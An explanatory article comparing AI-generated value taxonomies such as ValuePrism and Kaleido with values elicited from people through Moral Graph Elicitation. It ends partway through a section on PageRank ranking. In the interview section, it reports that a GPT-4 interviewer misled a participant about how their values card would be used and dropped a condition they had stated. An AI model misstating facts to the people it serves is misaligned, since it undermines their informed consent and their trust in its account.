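# Machine-generated value taxonomies compared with values elicited from the public

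## What does it mean to list the values at stake?

A value taxonomy is an organised list of values, sometimes grouped into kinds such as values, rights and duties. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use these lists to state which considerations bear on a situation that an AI system may face. They can ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, what matters in the situation, and the values in its answer are called generated values. They can also ask people about themselves in an interview, survey or deliberation, and the values people state are called elicited values. Asking a model is much faster than asking the public, so it matters whether a generated list can replace an elicited one.

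*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favour, while economic well-being has no bearing on it. Two people who agree on all of this may still act differently because one of them gives honesty more weight, and one person may feel pulled both ways. Listing the values shows what each choice gives up, but it does not settle what to do.

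### One value or several

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which do not reduce to a single one and may conflict. Monism is the opposing view that one ultimate value, or "supervalue", lies behind all the others. A utilitarian who holds that only pleasure matters in itself is a monist. Such a person thinks honesty and friendship are worth having because of the pleasure they bring, and would answer the question about the lie by adding up the pleasure each option would produce.

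The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) traces one argument for pluralism, based on regret, to the philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams. Someone who rightly chooses kindness to a friend over honesty may still reasonably regret the dishonesty. This would be odd if the options offered different amounts of the same good, since nobody regrets taking more of something over less of it. If honesty and kindness are different goods, the regret makes sense because the rejected option, though worse overall, offered something the chosen one did not. Pluralists must then explain how different values compare at all, a problem monists avoid. Some pluralists accept that in certain cases no rational ranking exists.

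Pluralism does not require relativism, though people often confuse the two. Sorensen and colleagues describe relativism as the position that no moral system is more correct than another. According to Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, the difference is that pluralists believe there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value. In the friend's case, a pluralist can take honesty and kindness seriously and still reject the fun of fooling people as a moral value. Without such limits, it is hard to say that an entry in any list of values is wrong.

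Political pluralism is the view that diversity benefits a democracy and that power should lie with many different groups. A person can hold this view without being a value pluralist, someone who believes that values are plural, and vice versa. The two views are easy to confuse when the subject is AI. A model may name a wide range of values for a situation while one company decides what to do with them, which would be value pluralism without political pluralism.

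Sorensen and colleagues take no firm side in these debates, and they hardly need to. Philosophers distinguish foundational pluralism, which holds that values are plural at the most basic level, from a weaker kind, which holds only that values are plural in everyday choices and may all serve one deeper value. Almost everyone accepts the weaker kind, so even a monist can use a list of values to help make decisions.

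### Values, rights and duties

Sorensen and colleagues sort their entries into three kinds:

- Values are the intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- Rights are entitlements or claims that individuals have against others or against society. They may be positive, like a right to education, or negative, like a right not to suffer harm.
- Duties are moral obligations that individuals owe to others or to society at large. They give a person reason to act whether or not the person wants to, and breaking one may justify blame.

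Values, rights and duties overlap in practice. One situation in the team's dataset is driving 50 miles an hour over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital. The dataset lists safety there as both a value and a right of other road users, and respect for the law as both a value and a duty to obey it. A long list may therefore contain fewer separate considerations than its length suggests.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a narrower definition, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In the paper's example, someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open and has to allow the intimacy the chooser wants from the evening, but only the second criterion is a value, because only it reflects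 what the chooser cherishes. The definition ties values to choices people actually make and has no separate categories for rights and duties. "Honesty" on one project's list is therefore a different sort of record from "honesty" on the other's.

### Why developers want a list

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the language model to score well. Sorensen, the first author of *Value Kaleidoscope*, argues in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) that this procedure implicitly assumes monism, because it maximises an averaged preference. The comparisons also carry little information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*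 (2026) notes that they omit why the rater preferred an answer, how strongly, and whether the rater was thinking of personal taste or the public good. If one rater prefers a chatbot that recommends the kind lie and another prefers one that recommends the truth, their votes cancel, and the data do not record that kindness or honesty was at stake.

Such procedures can hide disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, with about three people rating each answer. Raters of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, though on the five-point scale even "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as a difference. The team then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and varied how they handled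 disagreement. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. On this evidence, majority votes and consensus filters discard useful information, while averaging loses little, at least when the goal is less toxic output. But someone who sees only the average can't tell that people disagreed, or about what.

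*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training keeps only one response per prompt. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt, and could accept as many responses as they liked. Single-winner training keeps the response that the largest share of participants accept and drops the rest. For 79% of prompts, that meant dropping at least one other response that a majority had also accepted. One example in the paper is the date of Malaysia's independence, where 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.

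Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown this pattern, nearly the same as the 79% that did. The 79% establishes that picking one winner discards answers people find acceptable, but not that the discarded answers express different values. For that, Chua and colleagues rely on the reasons their participants wrote down. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, is similarly careful about how far its finding extends, and applies it to reward models only as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

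A second reason to want a list, which would hold even if nobody disagreed, is that training needs an alignment target, a specification of what an AI system should learn to do. Klingefjord and colleagues define this target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise. The target could say very little. For example, developers could tell a model to judge its own answers by whether they are "good" or "wise" and leave the rest to what it has absorbed from its training text. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this might work, but they object that nobody could then find out which values the model was using, or make sure that these were the best available values rather than average ones or ones skewed by the training data. If the target states its values, people can inspect and dispute them.

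Stating the content in words may still not be enough. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a bare instruction such as "be helpful to users" gives a model little to reason with. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helpfulness might mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts without the answers. They want a record of how values relate and why people hold them. When honesty conflicts with tact, a more comprehensive value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should give way. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of the friend and the lie, and a list reading "honesty, friend's well-being" does not contain it. Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord are among the paper's main contributors, and it presents their own method as a model of the approach. It describes the wider programme as still mostly theoretical.

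### Two projects

The main example of machine-generated values comes from Sorensen and colleagues, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. In 2023 they released ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties that OpenAI's model GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations. They used it to train a smaller model, Value Kaleidoscope or Kaleido, which names, explains and scores values for a new situation. They wanted to find out which human values, rights and duties large language models already contain, and to give other researchers an open resource for modelling plural values. In their documentation, they restrict the dataset to research and rule out real-world decision-making, advice and commercial use. They also state that they do not believe the contents are "necessarily a comprehensive set of representative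 human values". Using such a list in place of public input would therefore go beyond what its makers claim for it.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman set out to build an alignment target from what people say. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), a chatbot interviews people about their values, and people then judge which values are wiser. The result is a network of values called a moral graph. The work began at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, under the name Democratic Fine-Tuning. Edelman and Klingefjord described the plan in August 2023 in the institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, after it had won a grant from OpenAI for democratic processes. Two months later, in the institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, they reported a first run with 500 people, sampled to represent the US population. The academic paper followed in 2024 with Lowe, who did most of his part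 while a researcher at OpenAI. From the start, they wanted one model that Republicans, Democrats and eventually people around the world could all consider wise, but the 2024 paper does not train one.

### Reasonable, complete, authorised

People who call a list of values "good" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Raters can judge whether each listed value is reasonable by reading it beside the situation and deciding whether it belongs there. For the lie to a friend, they would accept honesty and reject economic well-being. Because they judge each entry separately, a list containing only honesty would get a perfect mark.

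A list's coverage is the share of the values people would raise that appear on it. Somebody asked about the lie might mention the damage to trust if the friend finds out, the friend's claim to know the truth before making a decision, or a religious rule against lying. It is hard to notice that any of these is missing when reading a fluent list somebody else wrote. A sound test of coverage needs answers from people who have not seen the list, and from enough different people that unusual concerns have a chance to come up.

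Whether anyone authorised the list's use depends on what people agreed to, which the list itself does not show. A person can think honesty matters without agreeing that a company may train a chatbot to weigh honesty against kindness for millions of users. Klingefjord and colleagues call a target legitimate when the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. Following political theorists, they separate input legitimacy, which requires that participants believe the process heard an appropriate group and counted its contributions fairly, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the results compare with those of other processes. A language model might produce exactly the list that a public would have written without anyone having consulted that public. Conversely, an assembly with the right to decide may approve a list that leaves out what a minority cares about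 most.

How much authorisation a list of values needs depends on how it is used. A researcher can study which values GPT-4 associates with lying without anyone's authorisation, but a company that trains a product on GPT-4's answers has made a choice on behalf of the people who will use it.

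## How does a language model generate values, rights and duties?

ValuePrism combines situations written by people with values generated by GPT-4. The situations came from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI that gave a moral verdict on any action a visitor typed in. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million of these queries. They removed questions by keyword search, then used Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, to filter out entries that described no action or were unrelated to morality.

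Much of what visitors had typed was toxic or sexually explicit. To stop this material from dominating, the team drew 95% of the situations from the milder queries. This also made the dataset more varied, raising the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to dataset length from 0.23 to 0.36.

The remaining 31,000 situations still reflect how people use a machine that judges actions. When the team grouped similar situations, by far the largest group, with 732 entries, concerned stealing bread to relieve hunger. Smaller groups covered killing or saving mosquitoes (77), whether to sacrifice one person to save several, as in the trolley problem (68), and lying to friends, often to protect their feelings (62). One visitor asked about killing a potato to save a frog. Many of these people were probably testing Delphi rather than seeking advice, so the number of times a value appears in ValuePrism is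 a poor guide to how often it matters in ordinary life.

### What the team asked GPT-4 for

GPT-4 received a prompt that defined values, rights and duties, and had to list "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including values that conflict. It also had to explain each entry in one to three sentences and label its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. GPT-4 could answer "N/A" if nothing applied. The prompt did not specify the people's country, religion or any other characteristic.

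Given the query "robbing for eating", GPT-4 listed survival and well-being as values supporting the robbery, and security and justice as values against it. It set a right to food against the victim's right to property, and a duty to survive against duties to respect property and uphold the law. It found no relevant rights for calling one's father on his birthday.

| Kind | Entries | Distinct entries | Average per situation |
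|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

The average value recurs about 23 times and the average duty fewer than six times. The table counts each wording of a duty as distinct, so its totals do not necessarily mean that GPT-4 generated three times as many different duties as values. For example, the dataset contains a "duty of honesty", a "duty to be honest", a "duty to be truthful" and a "duty to tell the truth", which the table counts as four duties.

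Generating the whole dataset cost $1,043.80, or about half a cent per entry. Paying people to check the entries for a tenth of the situations cost $4,680. The team used a model partly because listing every consideration is hard work, and they judged that hiring people to do it at this scale would be too expensive.

The other reason was breadth. Sorensen and colleagues found that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4's lists often covered more. They call this comparison anecdotal and give no figures for it. Even if GPT-4 does cover more than an individual, a public consultation pools many people's answers, and a thousand short lists together may cover more than one long list from GPT-4. The team also warns that GPT-4's output may be limited to the values of certain majority groups.

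### Kaleido's four tasks

The team then used ValuePrism to train Kaleido. They started from a version of Flan-T5 with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and also trained versions from 60 million to 11 billion. Training the three-billion version took 19 hours on two data-centre chips. Kaleido performs four tasks:

- Generation: given a situation, it writes a value, right or duty that might bear on it, such as "honesty" for the lie to a friend.
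- Relevance: given a situation and a value, it estimates how likely the value is to bear on the situation.
- Valence: it estimates the probabilities that the value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either.
- Explanation: it writes a sentence or two connecting the value to the action. Kaleido produces this text separately, so it does not reveal how the relevance and valence scores came about.

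The scores change with the details of a situation. Sorensen and colleagues tested "Leticia kisses Marco" and then added that Marco doesn't agree, or that he is sick. Consent could count either way in the original, but counted against the kiss when Marco didn't agree. Health became relevant only when he was sick. This sensitivity to context is an advantage over a fixed list, in which "consent" would look the same in every case.

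Kaleido's training examples for generation, valence and explanation came directly from GPT-4's answers. To learn relevance, Kaleido also needed examples of irrelevant values, which GPT-4 had not supplied. The team therefore paired each situation with values that GPT-4 had given for other situations, and labelled those pairs irrelevant. For example, they paired "punctuality" with making a dinner that only the cook likes, so the correct answer for that pair was "no". The relevance data contain about 437,000 examples, with roughly one mismatched pair for every real one.

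Kaleido's relevance score predicts whether GPT-4 would list a value, right or duty for a given situation. A score of 0.9 for honesty means that honesty closely resembles what GPT-4 would list. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat GPT-4's behaviour as a proxy for what people would find relevant. When they checked this proxy against people's judgments, they found a weak positive correlation. If GPT-4 consistently fails to list a relevant concern in some kind of situation, Kaleido learns to score that concern as irrelevant there.

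The mismatched pairs can also be wrong. Well-being bears on almost any action, for example, but GPT-4 did not list it every time. If the random draw pairs it with a situation where GPT-4 left it out, Kaleido learns that well-being is irrelevant there. The team does not describe any step to catch such cases.

On situations held back from training, the three-billion-parameter version matched the relevance labels 88.4% of the time and GPT-4's valence labels 80.8% of the time. The 11-billion version scored about one percentage point higher on each, while the 60-million version scored 66.0% and 59.7%. These figures measure how closely Kaleido matches GPT-4, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce GPT-4's mistakes.

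### From 100 candidates to a short list

A single run of the generation task produces one entry. To get a varied list, the team built a larger system around the model, which works as follows:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidates by beam search, a method that extends several word sequences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.
2. It scores every candidate for relevance, and the system sorts them from highest to lowest.
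3. Starting at the top, the system drops any candidate whose relevance falls below a threshold. Values, rights and duties each have their own threshold.
4. It compares each remaining candidate with the entries of the same kind that it has already accepted. If the wording or the meaning is too close, it drops the candidate. To compare meanings, it uses embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers.
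5. It returns the accepted entries with their relevance and valence scores.

The team chose the thresholds that made the system's output overlap most with GPT-4's lists. With these settings the system returns 8.2 entries on average, compared with 7.0 for GPT-4. Looser settings give 11.1 and stricter ones 5.0. The number of values the system reports as at stake in a situation therefore depends partly on a setting that a developer can change. No setting can add a concern that is missing from the 100 candidates.

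The system looks for duplicates only among entries of the same kind, so a value and a right that express the same concern can both remain in the output. Overlapping values can remain too. The published output for "driving at the maximum speed of the road" has eight entries. Six count against the action: safety, the right to safety, the right to life and physical integrity, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. Efficiency counts in favour, and freedom of movement could count either way. The six entries against the action express only two concerns, safety and the law, and the legal concern looks like a mistake, since driving at the speed limit is legal.

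### Adding the values up

Repetition matters more once someone uses the list to reach a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues stress that Kaleido's purpose is to model diverse values rather than make judgments, but they also show how to turn its output into one:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the action and *v* is an entry on the list. R(v|a) is the entry's relevance, and V(v|a) is its valence, given as probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". The formula multiplies each entry's valence by its relevance and adds the results.

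The lie to a friend illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of 0.05 for "supports", 0.85 for "opposes" and 0.10 for "either". The friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of 0.80 for "supports", 0.05 for "opposes" and 0.15 for "either".

| | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (× 0.9) | 0.045 | 0.765 | 0.090 |
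| Friend's well-being (× 0.8) | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Sum | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.210 |
| Share of the total (1.70) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The result leans slightly against the lie. If the list also contains "truthfulness", with the same numbers as honesty, the shares become 0.28, 0.60 and 0.12, and the lie looks clearly wrong even though the situation hasn't changed. If the list instead repeats the friend's well-being under the name "kindness", the shares become 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13, and the result favors the lie.

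A list therefore gives more weight to the concerns it divides more finely. A concern with three names counts about three times as much as a concern with one, although nobody decided that it should. This favors concerns that English has many words for, or that GPT-4 tends to phrase in several ways. Removing near-duplicates reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, as the driving example shows.

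The formula has another weakness, even when the list contains no duplicates. It weights entries by relevance, which is a probability rather than a measure of importance, so a trivial consideration that certainly applies can outweigh a serious one that only might apply. The formula also doesn't distinguish between values, rights and duties. The team defines duties as reasons that competing concerns do not easily override, yet a duty counts exactly as much as a value with the same score.

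The formula is easy to inspect. A user can see how much each entry contributed and can set any entry's weight to zero. The formula also predicts human moral judgments to some extent. The team tested it on four collections of these judgments without training it on them. On two, it was right 78% and 75% of the time, compared with 52% and 50% for always giving the most common answer. On the other two, it beat that baseline by less than two percentage points. Delphi, which had been trained on judgments of this kind, did better on all four.

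### Entropy as a sign of disagreement

The three shares can also indicate whether a situation is contentious. When nearly all the weight falls on one answer, the listed values support the same verdict, but when the weight is spread out, the verdict depends on which value a person puts first. Entropy measures this spread, from zero when one answer has all the weight to about 1.58 bits when each of the three has a third.

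Sorensen and colleagues tested this idea on two datasets. The makers of MoralChoice classed 687 of its scenarios as low in ambiguity and 680 as high. For the social norms in Social Chemistry, crowdworkers estimated what share of people would probably agree. The team counted a norm as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99% and controversial if it was below 50%. In both datasets, higher entropy was associated with more ambiguity or controversy, although nobody had trained Kaleido to detect either.

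This is useful evidence that generated values can flag hard cases. But the Social Chemistry labels are guesses about how far people agree, and leaving out the norms between 50% and 99% makes the task easier. Entropy also measures conflict among the entries on the list, not among people. If the list omits a religious minority's objection, the situation may look settled when it isn't. Duplicates also distort the measure. In the invented example, adding "truthfulness" lowers the entropy from 1.41 to 1.31 bits, which wrongly suggests that people agree more about the lie.

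### Taxonomies from other sources

ValuePrism combines situations written by people with values generated by a model. Other researchers have built machine-made taxonomies from different source material, and what they can learn from each one depends on that material.

GPT-4 wrote both the dilemmas and the values in *DailyDilemmas* (2024). The dataset contains 1,360 dilemmas and 301 values, according to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which reuses it. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, courage and empathy, among others, and silence to privacy and independence. Researchers present the choice to a model and infer its preferences from its answer, so a model that chooses disclosure is recorded as preferring courage to privacy even if only honesty influenced its choice.

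Generated scenarios can be useful for testing models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values, and compares the answers of twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules for model behaviour at 5 to 13 times the usual rate. Gaps in the list of values do less harm in a test like this than in an alignment target, because the test needs conflicts that expose unclear rules rather than a complete record of what the public values.

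#### Text written by models

Psychologists have long compiled lists of traits and values from dictionaries, on the theory that languages develop words for important differences between people. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to text written by language models. They aim to describe the models' own values, using categories that fit models better than those psychologists developed for people.

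The team collected model outputs from four earlier projects and broke most of them into short statements that express a value, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one. They then used Kaleido to identify the values behind these statements. Combining these with the values from one project that had asked models for them directly gave 127,407 mentions of 1,183 distinct values. The team then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent term of each pair, which left 123 values.

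Next, the researchers measured how strongly models expressed each of the 123 values. They gave each of 33 models 21 different instructions, such as to answer as an assistant that wants an exciting life, which made 693 combinations. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find which values tended to rise and fall together, and settled on five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

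Ye and colleagues compared their system with Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard framework of motives such as achievement, security and benevolence. Scores on their system's five groups were 87% accurate at predicting which of two models was safer, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four broad categories and 74% for his ten narrower ones, though the margins of error overlap. Their system also fitted the measurements better on most statistical indices but worse on one, and its main fit score of 0.68 is well below the 0.9 that researchers usually look for.

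The evidence that the list is complete is weaker than it looks. Ye and colleagues found that each of 512 real conversations between people and chatbots involved at least 6 of their 123 values, and 47.6 on average. But the list could still be missing something important, because they didn't check whether the conversations also involved values outside it. To support their use of Kaleido, they also cite high approval ratings from the ValuePrism study, but those ratings were for GPT-4's entries in the dataset, not for Kaleido's output.

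Kaleido's role also means that much of the result uses GPT-4's vocabulary. GPT-4 named the values in ValuePrism, Kaleido learned from them, and Ye and colleagues used Kaleido to label other models' text, all without any member of the public stating a value.

#### Text written by people

A model can also extract values from what people write. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) builds a hierarchy of values extracted this way from dilemmas that people posted online. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) applies Kaleido to the reasons that people and models give for moral judgments, and condenses the output into 60 values. People have some influence over the content when the method starts from their own words, but the model still names each value. *Growth First, Care Second?* cites earlier work showing that such methods can reproduce cultural and social biases in a model's training data.

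#### Real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the largest source of this kind. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments, such as advising on a career change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and summarised the values the assistant had shown, in one to four words each.

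The analysis found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses. The team grouped them by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. Practical values, such as efficiency and quality, made up 31.4% of all mentions. Epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%. Helpfulness was the most common value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, followed by professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Those five values accounted for nearly 24% of all mentions.

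These values mostly describe how Claude works, and can differ from the values at stake in the question. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks a different chatbot whether Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot's answer mentioned gambling, interest and deceit, which a list of the values at stake would need to include. The extracted values were instead epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. These accurately describe the chatbot's manner but give little help in deciding whether the trading is wrong.

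Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 distinct values from what users wrote. Nobody had asked the users what they valued, so these are not elicited values. The most common was authenticity, which appeared in 3.8% of conversations, most often in requests for marketing content, fiction and career materials. For privacy reasons, the team counted only values that users stated explicitly, while for Claude they also counted values that its behaviour implied. Comparing the two sets therefore exaggerates how much more often Claude expresses values. The team also discarded anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This protects users, but it removes some of the unusual concerns that would be most useful in a search for missing values.

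Six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. The team asked them to think of the values they would have named, then judge whether Claude's list included those values. They approved the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases and the users' values in 93.8%. This tests coverage better than asking whether each entry is reasonable. However, the team did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another, and 80 conversations are few for a taxonomy of this size. The team also notes that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own conversations, and that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures.

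Other researchers now use the taxonomy as a ready-made set of categories. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses one level of it to classify the values that models invoke when they argue about who is at fault. The paper warns that the categories come from one family of models, used only as chatbot assistants, and do not form a general moral framework.

#### A model's internal representations

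*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) sorts the 266 value clusters from *Values in the Wild* into four groups, based on how an open model called Olmo represents them internally. Attunement covers healthy relationships and emotional growth, rigor covers careful reasoning and good work, stewardship covers society's long-term welfare, and integrity covers honesty and professional norms. These groups only partly match the five categories that Huang and colleagues found for the same material. In both cases the researchers set the number of groups before the computer sorted the values, so the results don't show how many basic kinds of value there are.

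## How are values elicited from people and linked in a graph?

The researchers behind these taxonomies did not ask people what they value. Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) starts with that question. The 500 Americans in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues matched the country's population on age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and each went through four steps:

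1. The participant picks one of three prompts and tells a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when answering it.
2. GPT-4 turns the conversation into a values card, a short record of one value, and the participant can edit it.
3. The participant looks at other people's cards and selects those that would be wise to apply to the prompt.
4. The participant reads three short stories, each about someone who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another, and votes on whether that person became wiser.

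The votes in the last step produce the links of the moral graph. Each link runs from one card to another that people judged wiser.

### From a slogan to a values card

The team chose prompts that divide Americans. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to discipline a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

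People tend to answer such prompts with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot tries to find out what they pay attention to when they make a choice of that kind, which Klingefjord and colleagues call their attentional policies. It can ask about:

- Similar choices: what does the person attend to when choosing by the value they have mentioned?
- The good behind a rule: if the person offers a rule or slogan, what good thing does it exist to protect?
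- Personal history: when did the person live by this value, and what did they attend to then?
- Role models: whom does the person admire for living by it, and what would that individual attend to?

The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial gives examples of what these questions can reveal. Someone who says the girl should talk to a religious leader may want her to have wise mentors, and someone who says "her body, her choice" may think that people have to live with the decisions they make.

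The chatbot then checks that each policy matters to the person in itself, not just as a means to something else. GPT-4 writes up the policies that pass as a card with a title, a one-sentence instruction and a list. A card from the parenting prompt, "Igniting Curiosity", tells ChatGPT to spark genuine curiosity. Its list includes signs of curiosity in the user, chances to guide the user towards their passions, and moments when the user's eyes light up, which a text-only chatbot cannot see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that they ask people how they would respond themselves, and the best values for a person may not be the best ones for a machine.

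The list is meant to make a word like "honesty" precise. In the earlier example of lying to protect a friend's feelings, one honest person attends to doubts about their own claim, another to how the friend could misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true as they say them. Each of the three gets a different card in the paper. In a short talk on the method, Klingefjord told listeners to ignore the title and description and look at the list, because only the list makes clear whether two people share a value.

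The interview also excludes some views that people might express. In its plan for the process, the Meaning Alignment Institute used "white supremacy" as an example of a "bad value" that does not count as a value under its definition. If a person expressed it, the chatbot would keep asking questions until they reached a more relatable motive that the person could endorse, such as protecting their community. This makes agreement easier to reach, partly because the definition rules out some of the sharpest conflicts before anyone votes.

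### One interview

The paper includes a full transcript of an interview about the abortion prompt. The participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because life is sacred and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, the participant said they had once thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in their faith and changed their mind.

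When the chatbot asked what stood out from that time, the participant mentioned fear and worry, and added, "I did not fully consider the full outcome of my actions." In its next message, the chatbot described the participant as someone who does reflect on the full outcomes of their actions, and the participant did not correct it. GPT-4 then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. One of the card's four policies is about feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though the participant had used neither word.

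The participant replied "Yes exactly", but said the card should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". That was misleading, because the team was collecting cards for a shared graph and wanted one model for everyone. The participant repeated the condition and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value, but the card in the transcript applies to users of any religion.

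The card's central idea, that faith should guide the decision, came from the participant. Most people in the trial said their values cards expressed what they cared about. But even in this interview, which Klingefjord and colleagues present as a success, GPT-4 reversed one statement, added wording of its own and left out a condition the participant had stated three times.

### What "wiser" means

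A pile of cards does not tell a developer which one to follow when they conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues could have counted votes for each card, but they argue that this would favour average opinion over what people learn through experience. They ask instead which of two cards is wiser in a given context, and they define the word narrowly. A person considers one value wiser than another if, having learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second in that context. There are two main ways this can happen:

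- The new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one. A parent who insisted on discipline may realise that the point was always the child's sense of achievement, and that curiosity leads there more reliably.
- The new value balances the old one with other concerns, as respect for the other person can do when honesty conflicts with tact.

The first idea comes from Charles Taylor, the source of the paper's definition of values, and the second from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither idea requires an ultimate principle that ranks all values, so the definition is compatible with value pluralism. It also leaves some pairs unranked, such as igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which participants did not rank in the parenting case. A parent who moved from one to the other would have decided that something else matters, which the paper calls a shift in focus.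 The parent would gain wisdom by instead learning what the first value was really about.

Rankings also depend on context. A language model writes a short label for each context, such as "When advising someone in distress", and each link applies only in its labeled context. For example, curiosity could be wiser than discipline when a child lacks motivation but not when a child runs into the road.

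### Stories, votes and links

This definition is hard to apply to two bare lists, so the team has GPT-4 write a story for each comparison. A prompt first groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. GPT-4 then identifies what the two values have in common, what the change clarified about the first, and how each of its attentional policies changes. It uses these notes to write a first-person account, and participants answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator became wiser.

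In the published story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that required no discipline. The story is clear, but it concerns an adult with a hobby, whereas the prompt was about a boy who won't do his homework. The narrator also describes the change as an improvement, so voters read the case for moving from discipline to curiosity but not what discipline might offer that curiosity doesn't.

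According to the paper, a link enters the graph if a majority of voters agree that the second card is wiser in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report gives a stricter rule. It describes four possible answers: wiser, less wise, a separate concern, or unsure. The institute dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. The difference matters because a plain "no" can mean that the narrator became less wise or only changed the subject.

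The trial produced 100 links and, after duplicates were merged, 85 cards. The graph contained one small cycle, which is a loop of links (for example, A is wiser than B, B is wiser than C, and C is wiser than A). The team ignored those links when ranking the cards. They expect cycles on questions where groups are fighting over who wins, and they suggest settling those questions another way, such as by voting or giving people separate models.

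The graph's 100 links contain one small cycle, which suggests that people's judgments were fairly consistent, but few people voted on each link. If all 500 participants voted on three stories, they cast 1,500 votes. That is at most 15 per link on average, because some votes went to links that failed. A majority of 15 people is only eight. The full sample resembled the US population, but the few people who judged any one link may not have.

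### Ranking the cards with PageRank

Klingefjord and colleagues find the best card for a context using PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. In the moral graph, a card scores well if people judged it wiser than other cards that also score well.

If people judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A, the links run from B to A and from A to D. A and D each have one incoming link, so they tie on a simple count.

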